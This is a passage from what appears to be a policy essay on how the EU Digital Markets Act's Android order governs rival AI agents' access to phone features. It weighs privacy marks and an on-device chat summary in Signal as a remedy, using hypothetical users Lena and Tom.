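A regulator could let the gatekeeper try a feature on a limited number of users for a few months before opening it to rivals. This might suit a feature that listens to phone calls and warns elderly users when the caller sounds like a fraudster. Such a feature needs very deep access, and a year's delay could cost people their savings. The Android order does not appear to allow such a trial, because Google must give rivals new functions of the eleven features as soon as its own services get them.

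Identical limits are easiest to justify for private messages, because a delay is usually better than a leak that nobody can undo. They matter much less for changing screen brightness, where Google could move quickly without risking anyone's private information.

### Combining the remedies

A combination of remedies could give both Lena and Tom most of what they want. Signal would mark its chats as private, and Android would hide them from Gemini and ChatGPT alike. Signal would also declare one action, "summarise this chat", which any certified agent could start. A model inside Signal would write the summary with no network connection, and Signal would show it in its own window. Lena could use whichever agent she preferred, and no AI company would receive Tom's messages. In apps that show only the user's own information, such as a shopping list, rival agents would keep the same screen access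 as Gemini.

Signal would have to build the summary feature, and if it decided not to, Lena would go without it. The DMA can require equal treatment of agents, and Google's certification terms could require rivals to respect Signal's marks. Getting Google to respect them in its own agent would take new legislation, a successful data protection case or Google's agreement.
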